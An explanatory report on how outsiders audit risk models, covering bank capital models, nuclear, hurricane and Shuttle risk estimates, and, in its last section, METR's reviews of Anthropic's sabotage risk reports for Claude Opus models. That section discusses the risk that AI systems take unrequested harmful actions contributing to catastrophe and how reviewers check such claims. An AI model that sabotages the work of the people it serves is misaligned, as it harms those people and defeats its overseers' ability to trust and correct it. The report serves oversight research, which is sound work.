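The closest precedent for AI risk models is the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), which banks used for operational risk. The Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for operational risk* defines this as the risk of loss from failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. Fraud, computer failures and lawsuits all count. The AMA left the method to the bank, but a typical model worked like this:

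1. Fit a distribution to the number of losses in a year, often a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events with a steady average rate.
2. Fit another to the size of each loss, often a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve.
3. Simulate perhaps a million years by drawing a number of losses and a size for each.
4. Find the yearly total that only one simulated year in a thousand exceeds, and base the capital requirement on it.

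Most banks had not suffered many very large losses, so they filled in the tail of the loss distribution with other banks' losses and with scenarios from their own experts. A manager might estimate, for example, that unauthorised trading would cost the bank at least $500 million once in 200 years.

Suppose a bank has 25 losses a year on average, with a median of $100,000, and the logarithms of the losses have a standard deviation of 2. If *λ* is the average number of losses and *F*⁻¹ gives the loss at any percentile, then

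thousand-year total ≈ *F*⁻¹(1 − 0.001/*λ*) + (*λ* − 1) × average loss.

The first term is the loss that only one in 25,000 losses exceeds, here about $267 million. The other 24 losses add about $18 million, so the total is about $284 million. Five years of records, the usual minimum under the AMA, would contain only about 125 losses. Even if the lognormal curve is right and the median is known exactly, 125 losses are compatible with a standard deviation anywhere between about 1.75 and 2.25, so the thousand-year total could be anywhere from $110 million to $745 million.

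The manager's scenario can matter just as much. If unauthorised trading causes a loss of at least $500 million once in 200 years, the thousand-year total must be at least $500 million, whatever the other records contain. If such a loss happens once in 2,000 years, the total is about $390 million. A reviewer could not choose between these frequencies from the bank's history, because 50 years without such a loss would occur 78% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second.

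Supervisors could not test the final figure by waiting for breaches either. They would have needed about 3,000 years of records without a breach, from one bank or added up across many, to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of a breach was no more than one in a thousand. A breach would have been strong evidence that a bank's figure was too low, but 30 accurate models would together have produced only about one breach every 33 years.

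### Replacing the model with a formula

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to withdraw the AMA. In *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), it blamed the AMA's "inherent complexity" and the wide range of modelling practices, which made banks' results hard to compare. It said these problems had made capital calculations more variable and "eroded confidence" in capital ratios. Outsiders could not tell whether a difference between two banks' figures came from their risks or from their models, and that was enough for the Committee to act without showing that the banks' probabilities were too low.

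The final standard, published in December 2017, replaced all the earlier methods with one formula. It multiplies a component based on the bank's income and expenses by a factor based on its past losses:

capital = *B* × ln(*e* − 1 + (15*L*/*B*)^0.8).

*L* is the average yearly loss over ten years. *B* is 12% of the first €1 billion of a measure of the bank's business volume and 15% of the next €29 billion, with a higher rate above that. A bank with a volume of €2 billion has a *B* of €270 million. Its capital requirement is also €270 million if its losses average €18 million a year, and rises to €335 million if they average €36 million. The formula contains no probability estimates from the bank, so anyone with the bank's accounts and loss records can repeat the calculation.

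According to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*, each country could decide whether to use the loss data. The new rules took effect in the European Union in January 2025, and the European Banking Authority has since deleted the AMA from its procedures for approving banks' models. Katalysys' *UK Basel 3.1* gives January 1, 2027 as the date for Britain. In the United States, the banking agencies proposed a new package of capital rules on March 19, 2026, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog at Columbia Law School. Four days later the Basel Committee amended its own standard to settle how banks should count rental income from investment properties, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. Accountants can resolve that kind of question from a bank's books, but they could never determine a thousand-year loss that way.

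The formula can also be wrong. Risk.net's topic page on the new approach, *SMA*, reports that BNP Paribas's operational risk charge rose by 60% after the bank dropped its AMA model. The increase alone does not show whether the old model understated the risk or the formula overstates it.

Many practitioners defended the models. In Risk.net's *Discarding the AMA could become a source of op risk*, they called the withdrawal a "tantrum-like reaction" that the evidence did not support. The Institute of Operational Risk told the Basel Committee that a formula based on the past would miss emerging risks such as cybercrime and would not respond when a bank changed its strategy. It wanted banks to keep using scenarios and models in Pillar 2, the part of the capital rules in which supervisors consider each bank's own risks. Banks planned to reuse their models in this way, according to Risk.net's *Op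 risk modelling to survive move to SMA*. As the European deadline approached, risk managers quoted in *Op risk managers say models will survive phase-out of AMA* still saw good reasons to invest in the models.

The defence is reasonable for decisions that depend on comparisons. Suppose a model puts the thousand-year loss at $284 million, or $200 million with a new control on payments. Even if the true losses are three times as high in both cases, the control reduces the loss by about 30%. A capital requirement depends on the size of the loss, which is much harder to estimate. The models' survival is weaker evidence of their value than it may seem, because Pillar 2 can also affect a bank's capital, and the people defending the models often ran them. By the same argument, an AI developer could use a risk model to choose between safeguards, but a regulator would not accept the model's estimate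 of total risk as grounds for releasing a system.

### Same borrower, different probability

Loans default far more often than thousand-year losses occur, so researchers can check banks' default estimates against outcomes. Under Basel II, the capital required for a loan depends partly on the bank's estimate of the borrower's probability of default (PD) within a year. A bank can innocently report a low PD because it lends to safer firms, has different data, uses a different but legitimate method, or is optimistic. An unexpected recession can also make honest estimates look too low. To isolate the effect of incentives, researchers need cases in which only the reward for a low PD differs.

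Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found such cases in Germany. Banks moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. In the same year, two banks could therefore lend to the same firm when only one bank's PD for that firm affected its capital requirement. Among 45 banks studied from 2008 to 2012, PDs that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not, for the same firm in the same year. Correcting this gap for a typical unsecured loan would raise the required capital from €5.19 per €100 lent to between €5.85 and €6.09.

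| | PD affects capital | PD does not yet affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average PD reported by banks | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Yearly default rates, lowest to highest | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The recession cannot easily explain the difference, because it affected both groups of loans. The same banks' PDs were about right, or slightly too high, when they did not affect capital requirements. The interest rates suggest that the banks knew which loans were riskier, but Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates from repayment schedules and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

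The models that affected capital were slightly better at distinguishing firms that would default from firms that wouldn't, but the PDs they produced were too low overall. Worse models are therefore not a good explanation for the low PDs either. A validator who checked only how well the models ranked borrowers would have preferred the biased ones.

Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, if the requirements had used actual default rates. About €24.4 billion of this comes from the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs, for which banks reported an average of 0.06% and the actual rate was 0.53%. Random errors would produce some of that gap even if every bank were honest, because the lowest estimates are disproportionately those that happened to be too low. The €34.7 billion therefore probably overstates the bias. But random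 errors should also make the loans with the highest PDs default less often than predicted, and those loans defaulted about 1.2 times as often as predicted.

The bias seems to have entered through new loans. When a bank moved an existing borrower to the new rules, the borrower's PD did not change significantly. But PDs underestimated defaults more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have had less reason to record unfavourable "soft" information, such as a loan officer's doubts about a firm's managers. They stress that their paper is not about outright fraud. A loan officer can bias a PD by leaving information out, so a reviewer looking for altered figures or an unapproved model might have found neither.

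### Same loan, same quarter

US data allow an even closer match between borrowers, though without the same contrast in incentives. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) studied quarterly PDs from 15 banks for 14,870 large, shared loans between 2010 and 2013. They compared each bank's PD with the median for the same loan and found that banks with less capital reported lower PDs. The difference between a bank with little capital and one with a lot could reach 1 percentage point, when the median PD was 0.7%. For a typical loan, that could change the required capital by about a third.

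Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, because an optimistic bank might both report low probabilities of default (PDs) and choose to hold little capital, without intending to mislead anyone. The link between capital and PDs remained. It was stronger for large loans, which matter more to a bank's total, and for privately owned firms, which outsiders know less about. PDs from banks with little capital also explained less of the variation in interest rates on the loans those banks arranged. If these banks had merely been optimistic, their interest rates should have followed their PDs as closely as other banks' did.

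The way capital ratios are calculated does not explain the pattern either. Regulators measure a bank's capital relative to the risk of its assets, so reporting lower PDs raises its reported capital ratio. That alone would link low PDs with high capital ratios, the opposite of what Plosser and Santos found. Private information could still explain some differences, but only if a bank's information about its borrowers became more favourable whenever its own capital fell.

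The comparison is less useful for measuring the size of the bias. Each loan had PDs from only 2.4 banks on average, so the median was often the midpoint of two estimates. If all 15 banks had reported half the true PD, they would all have matched the median, and the comparison would have shown no bias.

### Breaches after bad quarters

Researchers can compare a bank's forecasts of trading losses with its daily results. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly records from large American, European and Canadian banks for 2002 to 2013. If a bank's 99% loss limits are right, its losses should exceed them about 0.63 times in a quarter of 63 trading days. The average was 0.09 times per quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. A reviewer who saw only the average for all twelve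 years, 0.54, would have thought the banks slightly too cautious.

Breaches were also more common after a bank lost capital. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, an increase of about twice the sample average. Begley and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between banks and for events that affected the whole market in a given quarter.

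A bad model could produce the same pattern if it failed in the crisis, cost the bank money, and then kept failing. To test this explanation, Begley and colleagues used the boundary between Basel's green and yellow zones, which a bank crosses with its fifth breach in a year. A bank just below the boundary has a stronger reason to avoid another breach than a bank just above it, which has already incurred much of the cost. In the next quarter, banks just above the boundary had almost five times as many breaches as those just below it. A model seems unlikely to become that much worse between the fourth breach and the fifth.

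This evidence is still weaker than the German comparison because the banks held different portfolios. A bank with five breaches may own assets whose prices are still swinging widely. Begley and colleagues got similar results after controlling for exposure to the stock market and to mortgage securities, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

### Asking every bank about the same portfolio

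Supervisors can compare banks' models by asking every bank to estimate the risk of the same hypothetical portfolio. When the Basel Committee tried this with 15 banks' trading models, some results were 3% of the median and others more than 2,500%, according to Risk.net's *Bank analysts spooked by huge gulfs in Basel RWA review*. The Committee's 2013 review of loans also found considerable variation in banks' risk calculations, and its *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) extended that work with data from 35 major banks. Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements* points out that estimates would differ somewhat even if no bank tried to game the rules, so a wide spread doesn't prove dishonesty.

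The European Union repeats the exercise every year. For EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026), 43 banks assessed portfolios built from the same 105 financial instruments. EBA measures disagreement with the interquartile dispersion,

(*Q*₃ − *Q*₁) / (*Q*₃ + *Q*₁),

where a quarter of the banks' estimates lie below *Q*₁ and a quarter lie above *Q*₃. The last column of the table converts the average dispersion into a ratio.

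| What the banks estimated | Average dispersion | *Q*₃ as a multiple of *Q*₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-day loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded | 14% | 1.3 |
| The same, based on a past period of market stress | 27% | 1.7 |
| One-year loss from defaults and downgrades with a 0.1% chance of being exceeded | 43% | 2.5 |

Banks disagreed most about the one-year loss, which uses the same one-in-a-thousand standard as the AMA. It was also the hardest to investigate, because the standard is so extreme and the period so long that EBA could not recalculate it from the banks' daily gains and losses, as it could for many of the ten-day figures. The dispersion for the one-year loss has stayed between 42% and 49% since 2020, while for the ten-day loss it fell from 27% in 2021 to 14%, partly because markets calmed after the Covid pandemic. EBA leaves out extreme values that probably come from mistakes,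 so the banks' original answers varied more than the table shows.

Before the EBA compares the banks' risk estimates, it checks that they agree on what each instrument is worth today. In 2024 the values for foreign exchange instruments had an average dispersion of 19%. Much of this apparent disagreement came from banks reading the instructions differently, and the dispersion dropped to 3% after the EBA clarified how to record one type of contract.

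The EBA can also hold one modelling choice fixed and see how much the banks' estimates still differ. For example, estimates of losses under stress vary less among banks that use the same stress period. Among banks that all simulate the ten-day loss from past market moves, the estimates are closer together but still differ, so the choice of simulation method explains only part of the spread. The EBA sends the outliers to national supervisors, who question the banks. The supervisors could explain nearly all the cases in which a bank's capital requirement seemed too high or too low.

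The European Banking Authority (EBA) did not collect results from banks' internal market risk models in 2026. It expects most of the banks to move to a standard formula for market risk, as they already have for operational risk.

### A common test for AI developers

A reviewer could run a similar exercise with AI developers. Each developer would receive the same written description of an AI system that can solve certain cybersecurity tasks, safeguards that block a stated share of harmful requests, and 50 criminal groups that attack companies of a given size. The developers would estimate the chance of success at each step of an attack. They should also answer a question with a known answer, such as last year's average ransom payment, to show whether they interpret the definitions the same way.

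There are far fewer leading AI developers than banks, so quartiles would mean little. The reviewer could also get estimates from security firms, insurers and public research institutes, which gain nothing if a particular AI system goes on sale. If five developers put the chance of success at about 4% and five outside groups put it at about 10%, the reviewer would have good reason to ask both sides for their evidence.

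It would also help to include a case that closely resembles a system one developer is about to release. Suppose this developer estimates a 10% chance of success in the common case but uses 4% in its own release assessment. The reviewer could then make nearly the same comparison as Behn and colleagues, between an estimate that affects a decision and one that does not. The developer would have to explain the difference, and might have a good reason for it, such as stronger safeguards.

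A developer that expects this comparison can lower both estimates. Plosser and Santos warn of a related problem, in which banks report what they expect other banks to report instead of what they believe. The reviewer should therefore collect all the answers before showing anyone the results. The reviewer also should not penalise a developer merely for being far from the median, because the outlier may be the most accurate, as it would be if four developers said 2%, one said 8% and the true figure was 10%.

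Even when all participants answer honestly, comparing their estimates cannot reveal an error they all share. AI developers use many of the same benchmarks and crime reports, and all of them benefit from low estimates, so their answers could all be one-fifth of the correct values and still agree. Behn and colleagues could detect an error common to many banks because they also knew which borrowers had defaulted.

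## How do outside reviewers audit models of nuclear accidents and hurricanes?

Reactor meltdowns, the strongest hurricanes and Space Shuttle losses are much rarer than loan defaults, so reviewers cannot compare thousands of forecasts with outcomes. Outsiders have still examined the probabilities for all three and found serious errors, but they could rarely provide reliable replacements.

### The Reactor Safety Study

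The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, estimated how often an American power reactor would overheat and melt its core. This had never happened in a commercial reactor, so a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen calculated the probability from smaller failures, using event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system that may then work or fail. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and works back to the faulty parts and human errors that could cause it. The team estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and expected the true figure to be within a factor of five of that.

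In 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study. They had the failure data and the results for each accident sequence, which the NRC had published in long appendices. Even so, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the study "inscrutable" because the reviewers found it very hard to follow any calculation from start to finish.

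The reviewers accepted event trees and fault trees as sound logic. Their sharpest criticism concerned a calculation about control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to enter. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail with a probability of 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects every rod, the probability is 10⁻⁶. The team treated these figures as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean:

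√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

The calculation took the midpoint between a lower and an upper bound on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the two bounds would have been about 500 times higher. The reviewers considered the lower bound absurd and saw no reason to think the truth lay at the logarithmic midpoint. They wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". Some NRC staff had kept defending the calculation, and the reviewers blamed this on a "siege mentality".

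Operating experience gave the reviewers a better estimate for the shutdown system as a whole. During a test, operators of a German reactor had found the system out of order. This was one failure in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience. With monthly tests, a fault lasts about two weeks on average before anyone finds it, so the chance that the system is out of order when needed is

1/659 × 2/52 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵,

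or four to five times the study's estimate.

Lewis and colleagues also objected that the team had studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic pump shut-off that cut the calculated risk from a failed shutdown tenfold, and many of the 98 lacked it. The reviewers doubted the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. They were less concerned that the team had fitted a lognormal curve to nearly all its data, because a different curve would probably have changed the inputs by no more than a factor of two or three.

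The reviewers concluded that the factor of five was too small, but declined to suggest another. They also couldn't say whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, because they had found errors in both directions. When an interviewer for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* asked Lewis whether the findings might be right without anyone being able to measure it, he said that was "exactly right."

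Error bounds that are too narrow can also make the average too low. Suppose one in 20,000 is the median of a lognormal distribution. If 90% of the distribution lies within a factor of five of the median, the average is about one in 12,400. If the factor is 20, with the same median, the average is about one in 3,800.

The electricity industry's reviewers were less critical, but they disagreed with each other. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, prepared by the consultancy Science Applications, concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bounds 13 times too narrow. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, cites an industry report that found the bounds "perhaps understated" but not necessarily "greatly understated". There was too little data to settle the disagreement.

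In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary, which Lewis and colleagues had found misleading. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open after a routine disturbance, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had ranked disturbances, small leaks and human error among the important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was neglecting them. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the study regained its credibility after the accident. The accident supported the study's ranking of the dangers, but was much weaker evidence for its estimate of the probability of a core melt.

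### How nuclear reviewers now treat uncertainty

In 1989 the NRC drafted a successor study of five plants and asked for a peer review before relying on the results. Today it uses both calculated probabilities and engineering judgement to regulate reactors.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in its guidance, NUREG-1855. Parameter uncertainty concerns the value of an input, such as the failure rate of a pump, and analysts carry it through the calculation as a distribution. Model uncertainty arises when experts disagree about how something works, so analysts try the rival assumptions and see whether the decision changes. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the risk model leaves out. Analysts can sometimes show that a known omission is too small to matter. For omissions that nobody has thought of, the NRC relies on safety margins and several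 layers of protection instead of a probability.

In the network attack example, the range of 0.1 to 0.7 for the probability of gaining administrator rights is parameter uncertainty. Whether the attackers' skill makes success at different steps correlated is model uncertainty, and whether the model has overlooked an insider is completeness uncertainty. A reviewer who receives only a distribution of losses may therefore see only the parameter uncertainty.

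Earthquake risk required a different sort of review, because its inputs depend heavily on expert judgement. In the 1980s, two large studies of reactor sites in the eastern United States gave very different average estimates for the same places. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis review, examined why. In 1997 it concluded that many of the main pitfalls in such studies were procedural, and proposed four levels of elicitation:

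1. A small team reviews the published evidence and forms a judgement.
2. The team also questions the researchers behind the main data and theories.
3. The team brings these researchers together in workshops, where they defend their views and challenge one another.
4. A panel of experts evaluates the evidence, each expert gives a separate assessment, and a facilitator combines them.

At the two higher levels, a standing panel of peer reviewers follows the whole project. Its members attend the workshops, comment in writing while the team can still revise its work, and report at the end on both the procedure and the technical reasoning. They check whether the team considered the full range of defensible views and justified the weight it gave each one. A reviewer who receives only the finished report can't see which views the team dropped.

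Unlike Cooke's method, the panel does not score the experts on questions with known answers, so it can approve a careful judgement that is wrong. The higher levels also take years, which is acceptable for a fault line that will hardly change in that time, but an AI developer might release several new systems before the panel finishes.

### Counting meltdowns and near misses

By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years implies about 0.7 melts over that period. Whether the actual number discredits the study depends on how one counts melts.

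| What counts | Observed | Chance of at least this many if the study was right |
|---|---|---|
| Every melted core: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 5 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Every accident, with Fukushima as one | 3 | about 1 in 27 |
| American reactors only, with about 3,600 reactor-years | 1 | about 1 in 6 |

The first row is the least convincing because the calculation assumes that reactors melt down independently, whereas a single tsunami disabled all three Fukushima reactors. The last row best matches the reactors that the study covered, but one accident is too few to tell a rate of one in 20,000 from a rate several times higher. Chernobyl belongs in an estimate of the world's nuclear risk, but it is weak evidence about the study's inputs because the reactor had a Soviet design that the study never considered.

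Near misses provide more data. If a plant loses one of two backup systems when it needs them, and the other has a 1% chance of failing, the event counts as one-hundredth of a core melt. In 1982, analysts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory added up such fractions for American reactors from 1969 to 1979 and estimated a few core melts per thousand reactor-years, dozens of times the Reactor Safety Study's rate. The nuclear industry objected that the analysts had given too little credit to equipment and operators that could have prevented a core melt.

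The dispute was hard to resolve because the 1% in the example is itself an estimate from a risk model. Near misses show which failures happen, but not how close each came to disaster.

### Florida's hurricane commission

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, which the state created in 1995, examines the simulations that insurers use to set home insurance prices. Its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) contains 38 standards, which cover the weather, statistics, damage to buildings, insurance calculations, software and general matters such as staff qualifications. The commission revises the standards every two years. An insurer that asks to change its prices has to use methods or models that the commission has accepted, without adjusting them. This gives the companies that build the models a strong reason to cooperate.

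A professional team of meteorologists, statisticians, engineers, actuaries and computer scientists visits each company. The team can examine code, claims data and trade secrets, and question the person responsible for each part of the model. It also has the company run tests under its supervision, so nobody can adjust the model beforehand to produce a good answer. The next visits will be between January and April 2027.

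The company must compare its simulated storms with the historical record. In the commission's 125-year table, an average of 0.6 hurricanes a year reached Florida. Suppose storms in a simple model arrive independently at that rate.

| Hurricanes in a year | Years in the record | Years expected under the simple model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 | 69 |
| 1 | 31 | 41 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 |
| 3 or more | 4 | 3 |

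If the simple model were right, a mismatch at least this large would occur about one time in ten, so the record doesn't rule the model out. The record is much less useful for extreme storms. It includes only three landfalls in category 5, the strongest, which is compatible with an average of between one in 14 years and one in 200 years. No storm of category 3 or above came ashore in northeast Florida, so the record sets only an upper bound of about 2.4% a year for such landfalls there.

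The companies also use the same historical storms to fit and validate their models, so a good match is partly a result of the fitting. Insurance claims provide a separate check on the damage estimates. Each company must simulate specific past hurricanes, including Irma in 2017 and Ian in 2022, and show that its simulated losses are not systematically too high or too low. Because the storms are known, this tests how the model turns a hurricane into damage, regardless of how often it predicts such storms.

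Companies must vary all the inputs together in the sensitivity tests, because changing one at a time can miss interactions. They must also calculate how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in the result, and explain what they did about the findings. Another standard limits the error from too few simulation runs to 2.5% of the estimated loss in each county.

### What does confidentiality cost the public?

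The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology found that companies refused to reveal trade secrets at public meetings, where competitors could hear them, but would reveal everything in private. State law therefore allows closed meetings on trade secrets. The commission must still vote in public, and it publishes the final submissions and the professional team's reports. But a company can remove from a report anything it considers secret. If the team disagrees, the material goes into a sealed envelope for the closed meeting.

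A company may also withhold its comparison with the claims of Citizens, Florida's state-backed insurer. Homeowners then cannot see one of the most informative tests of a model that helps set their premiums, and independent researchers cannot check for errors the professional team missed, so the public has to trust a small group of reviewers. The commission's November 2025 member list showed five of its twelve seats vacant, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer systems.

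The arrangement still seems better than either alternative. Full publication might have kept some companies away, and without the visits nobody outside the companies would have seen the code. The state also has a partial remedy in the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model, which is publicly funded, must pass the same review, and gives officials an independent estimate to compare with the commercial ones.

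The commission defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards, and says this does not necessarily mean that the model agrees exactly with known facts. Six models met the 2023 standards, but an error in the historical record could affect all of them.

### The Space Shuttle estimates

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about one in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

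The chance of at least one loss in the first 25 flights was 22% under the engineers' estimate of one in 100 per flight, and about one in 4,000 under the managers' estimate. A single accident was therefore strong evidence against the managers' estimate, but it couldn't show that the engineers' was correct.

Feynman also used earlier solid-fuel rockets as a reference class. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about one in 24. NASA could argue that it chose and inspected its parts more carefully, and Feynman accepted that this might bring the rate below one in 100. But the managers would have had to explain why their estimate was several thousand times lower than the historical rate. A reviewer could have used the same record to demand that explanation before the first launch.

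NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. Around the end of the programme, NASA applied its latest risk model to earlier versions of the spacecraft and estimated the risk at about one in ten for the early flights and one in 90 for the last ones. The engineers' figure was therefore much better than the managers', but may still have been ten times too low in the early years. At one in ten, the chance of completing the first 24 flights safely would have been only 8%, so either NASA was lucky or the retrospective estimate is somewhat too high. Unlike anyone estimating the risk in 1981, the analysts also knew which faults had destroyed two Shuttles.

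### Conditions that AI risk estimates lack

The reviewers in these cases could do more than judge whether an argument sounded plausible. The table compares what they had to work with and what is available for models of AI misuse.

| | Reactors | Hurricanes | Shuttle | AI misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data on parts or steps | Failures of valves, pumps and rods | Wind measurements and insurance claims | Rocket flights and engine tests | Benchmark scores, but few records of failed attacks |
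| Record of the whole event | No commercial core melt before 1979 | 125 years of landfalls | 24 flights before the first loss | Some crime data, but little or nothing on the worst harms |
| Power to refuse | The NRC licenses reactors | The commission can reject a model | None for outsiders before the accident | No agreed standards to enforce |
| Stability | Similar plants for decades | Slow changes in climate and buildings | Gradual changes to one design | Major new systems within months |

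Reviewers can audit a reactor model without a record of a whole accident if they have data on the parts. AI risk models often lack both kinds of evidence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* adds that outside researchers often have no access to a system's weights, and that even the developers have no complete blueprint of how it works. A nuclear engineer can trace a pipe on a drawing and work out what happens if it breaks, but nobody can yet reliably do this kind of analysis on a large AI system.

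Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that analysts can specify and bound the ways reactors and aircraft fail, but cannot do so for advanced AI. The difference is real, but the Lewis review suggests that it is partly one of degree, since in 1978 the reviewers were still unsure about fires, earthquakes and causes that disable several systems at once. Nuclear analysts learned to specify many of these failures by studying similar plants for decades, but AI systems change too quickly for that.

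Giving AI regulators legal power over risk models would be easier than getting the data to check them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* outlines an arrangement in which developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Jackson and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Florida's inspectors can name the standard that a hurricane model has failed, but an AI regulator would first have to write such standards. It could start with those that don't require a record of disasters, such as supervised test runs and full access to the inputs.

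Deliberate attackers are a further difficulty because they adapt to new defences. The Reactor Safety Study left sabotage out of its probabilities, and the problem does not arise with hurricanes, which do not adapt.

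## What have outside reviewers of AI risk estimates been able to check?

Since 2025, outsiders have reviewed several documents in which AI developers argue that their systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Most are written arguments that state their conclusions in phrases such as "very low" instead of probabilities. The reviewers could question the reasoning and ask for missing evidence, but they had almost no input distributions to audit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, has done most of these reviews, mainly of Anthropic's reports.

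### Anthropic's first report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerns the risk that two AI systems, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, would take harmful actions that nobody asked for and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic, which calls this sabotage risk, listed nine pathways and concluded that the overall risk was very low but not negligible.

METR had a little over two months for its review. It received the unredacted report, an internal Anthropic team's draft review, and sample data from earlier tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that researchers knew of nothing else essential about the system's dangerous abilities. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. It had completed one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistency. A single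 interview is a weak check, because if each employee had a 30% chance of noticing a false answer, one interview would fail to reveal it 70% of the time. Five interviews would fail 17% of the time.

Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the reasoning the system writes out before it replies. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Readers of the published version could not have found this mistake, because the records were inside the company, which had misjudged them.

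METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimate of how much the effective computing power used in training had increased from earlier models to Opus 4. The estimate helped to rule out a sudden jump in ability. METR considered it and some details about Opus 4.1 the only redacted material that mattered to its assessment. On this point, the public had to trust METR, which in turn had to trust Anthropic. The whole process relied on good-faith answers and would probably not have caught a developer that set out to deceive the reviewers.

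An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. METR calls an issue significant if it adds meaningful uncertainty to a claim without overturning the main conclusion, and it found no issue serious enough to overturn that conclusion. One minor issue matters a great deal for an audit of inputs: the report did not make clear which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. A reviewer can find this out in a simulation by running a sensitivity analysis, but with a written argument has to ask the author or guess.

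### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a report on a newer system, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* describes three weeks of exchanges in which METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published its reviews of both versions and recommends reading its review of the original. This is good practice, because a reader who sees only the corrected report cannot tell how many errors got past the developer's own checks.

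The closest thing to an input probability in this report came from a staff survey. Anthropic relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees to show that Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level researcher. At first, three of them called it likely that the system could replace such a researcher within three months, given better tools, and two thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and according to the report, none of the 16 then believed that the system could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR suspected that the follow-up had put pressure on the five employees but could not tell how much.

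The same survey therefore gives either 0% or 31%, depending on which answers one counts. Even the 0% is weak evidence, because if the 16 were a random sample, up to 17% of the staff could still hold the view that none of the 16 reported, according to the zero-event formula. Both figures also measure how many employees think a system can do a job, which is different from the probability that it can.

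Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated what Opus 4.6 could do. METR became slightly less worried about the ability it tested, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in the other experiments. This reasoning is sound when inputs come from a single source, because a mistake in one is evidence about the process that produced them all.

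METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident in this because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the system.

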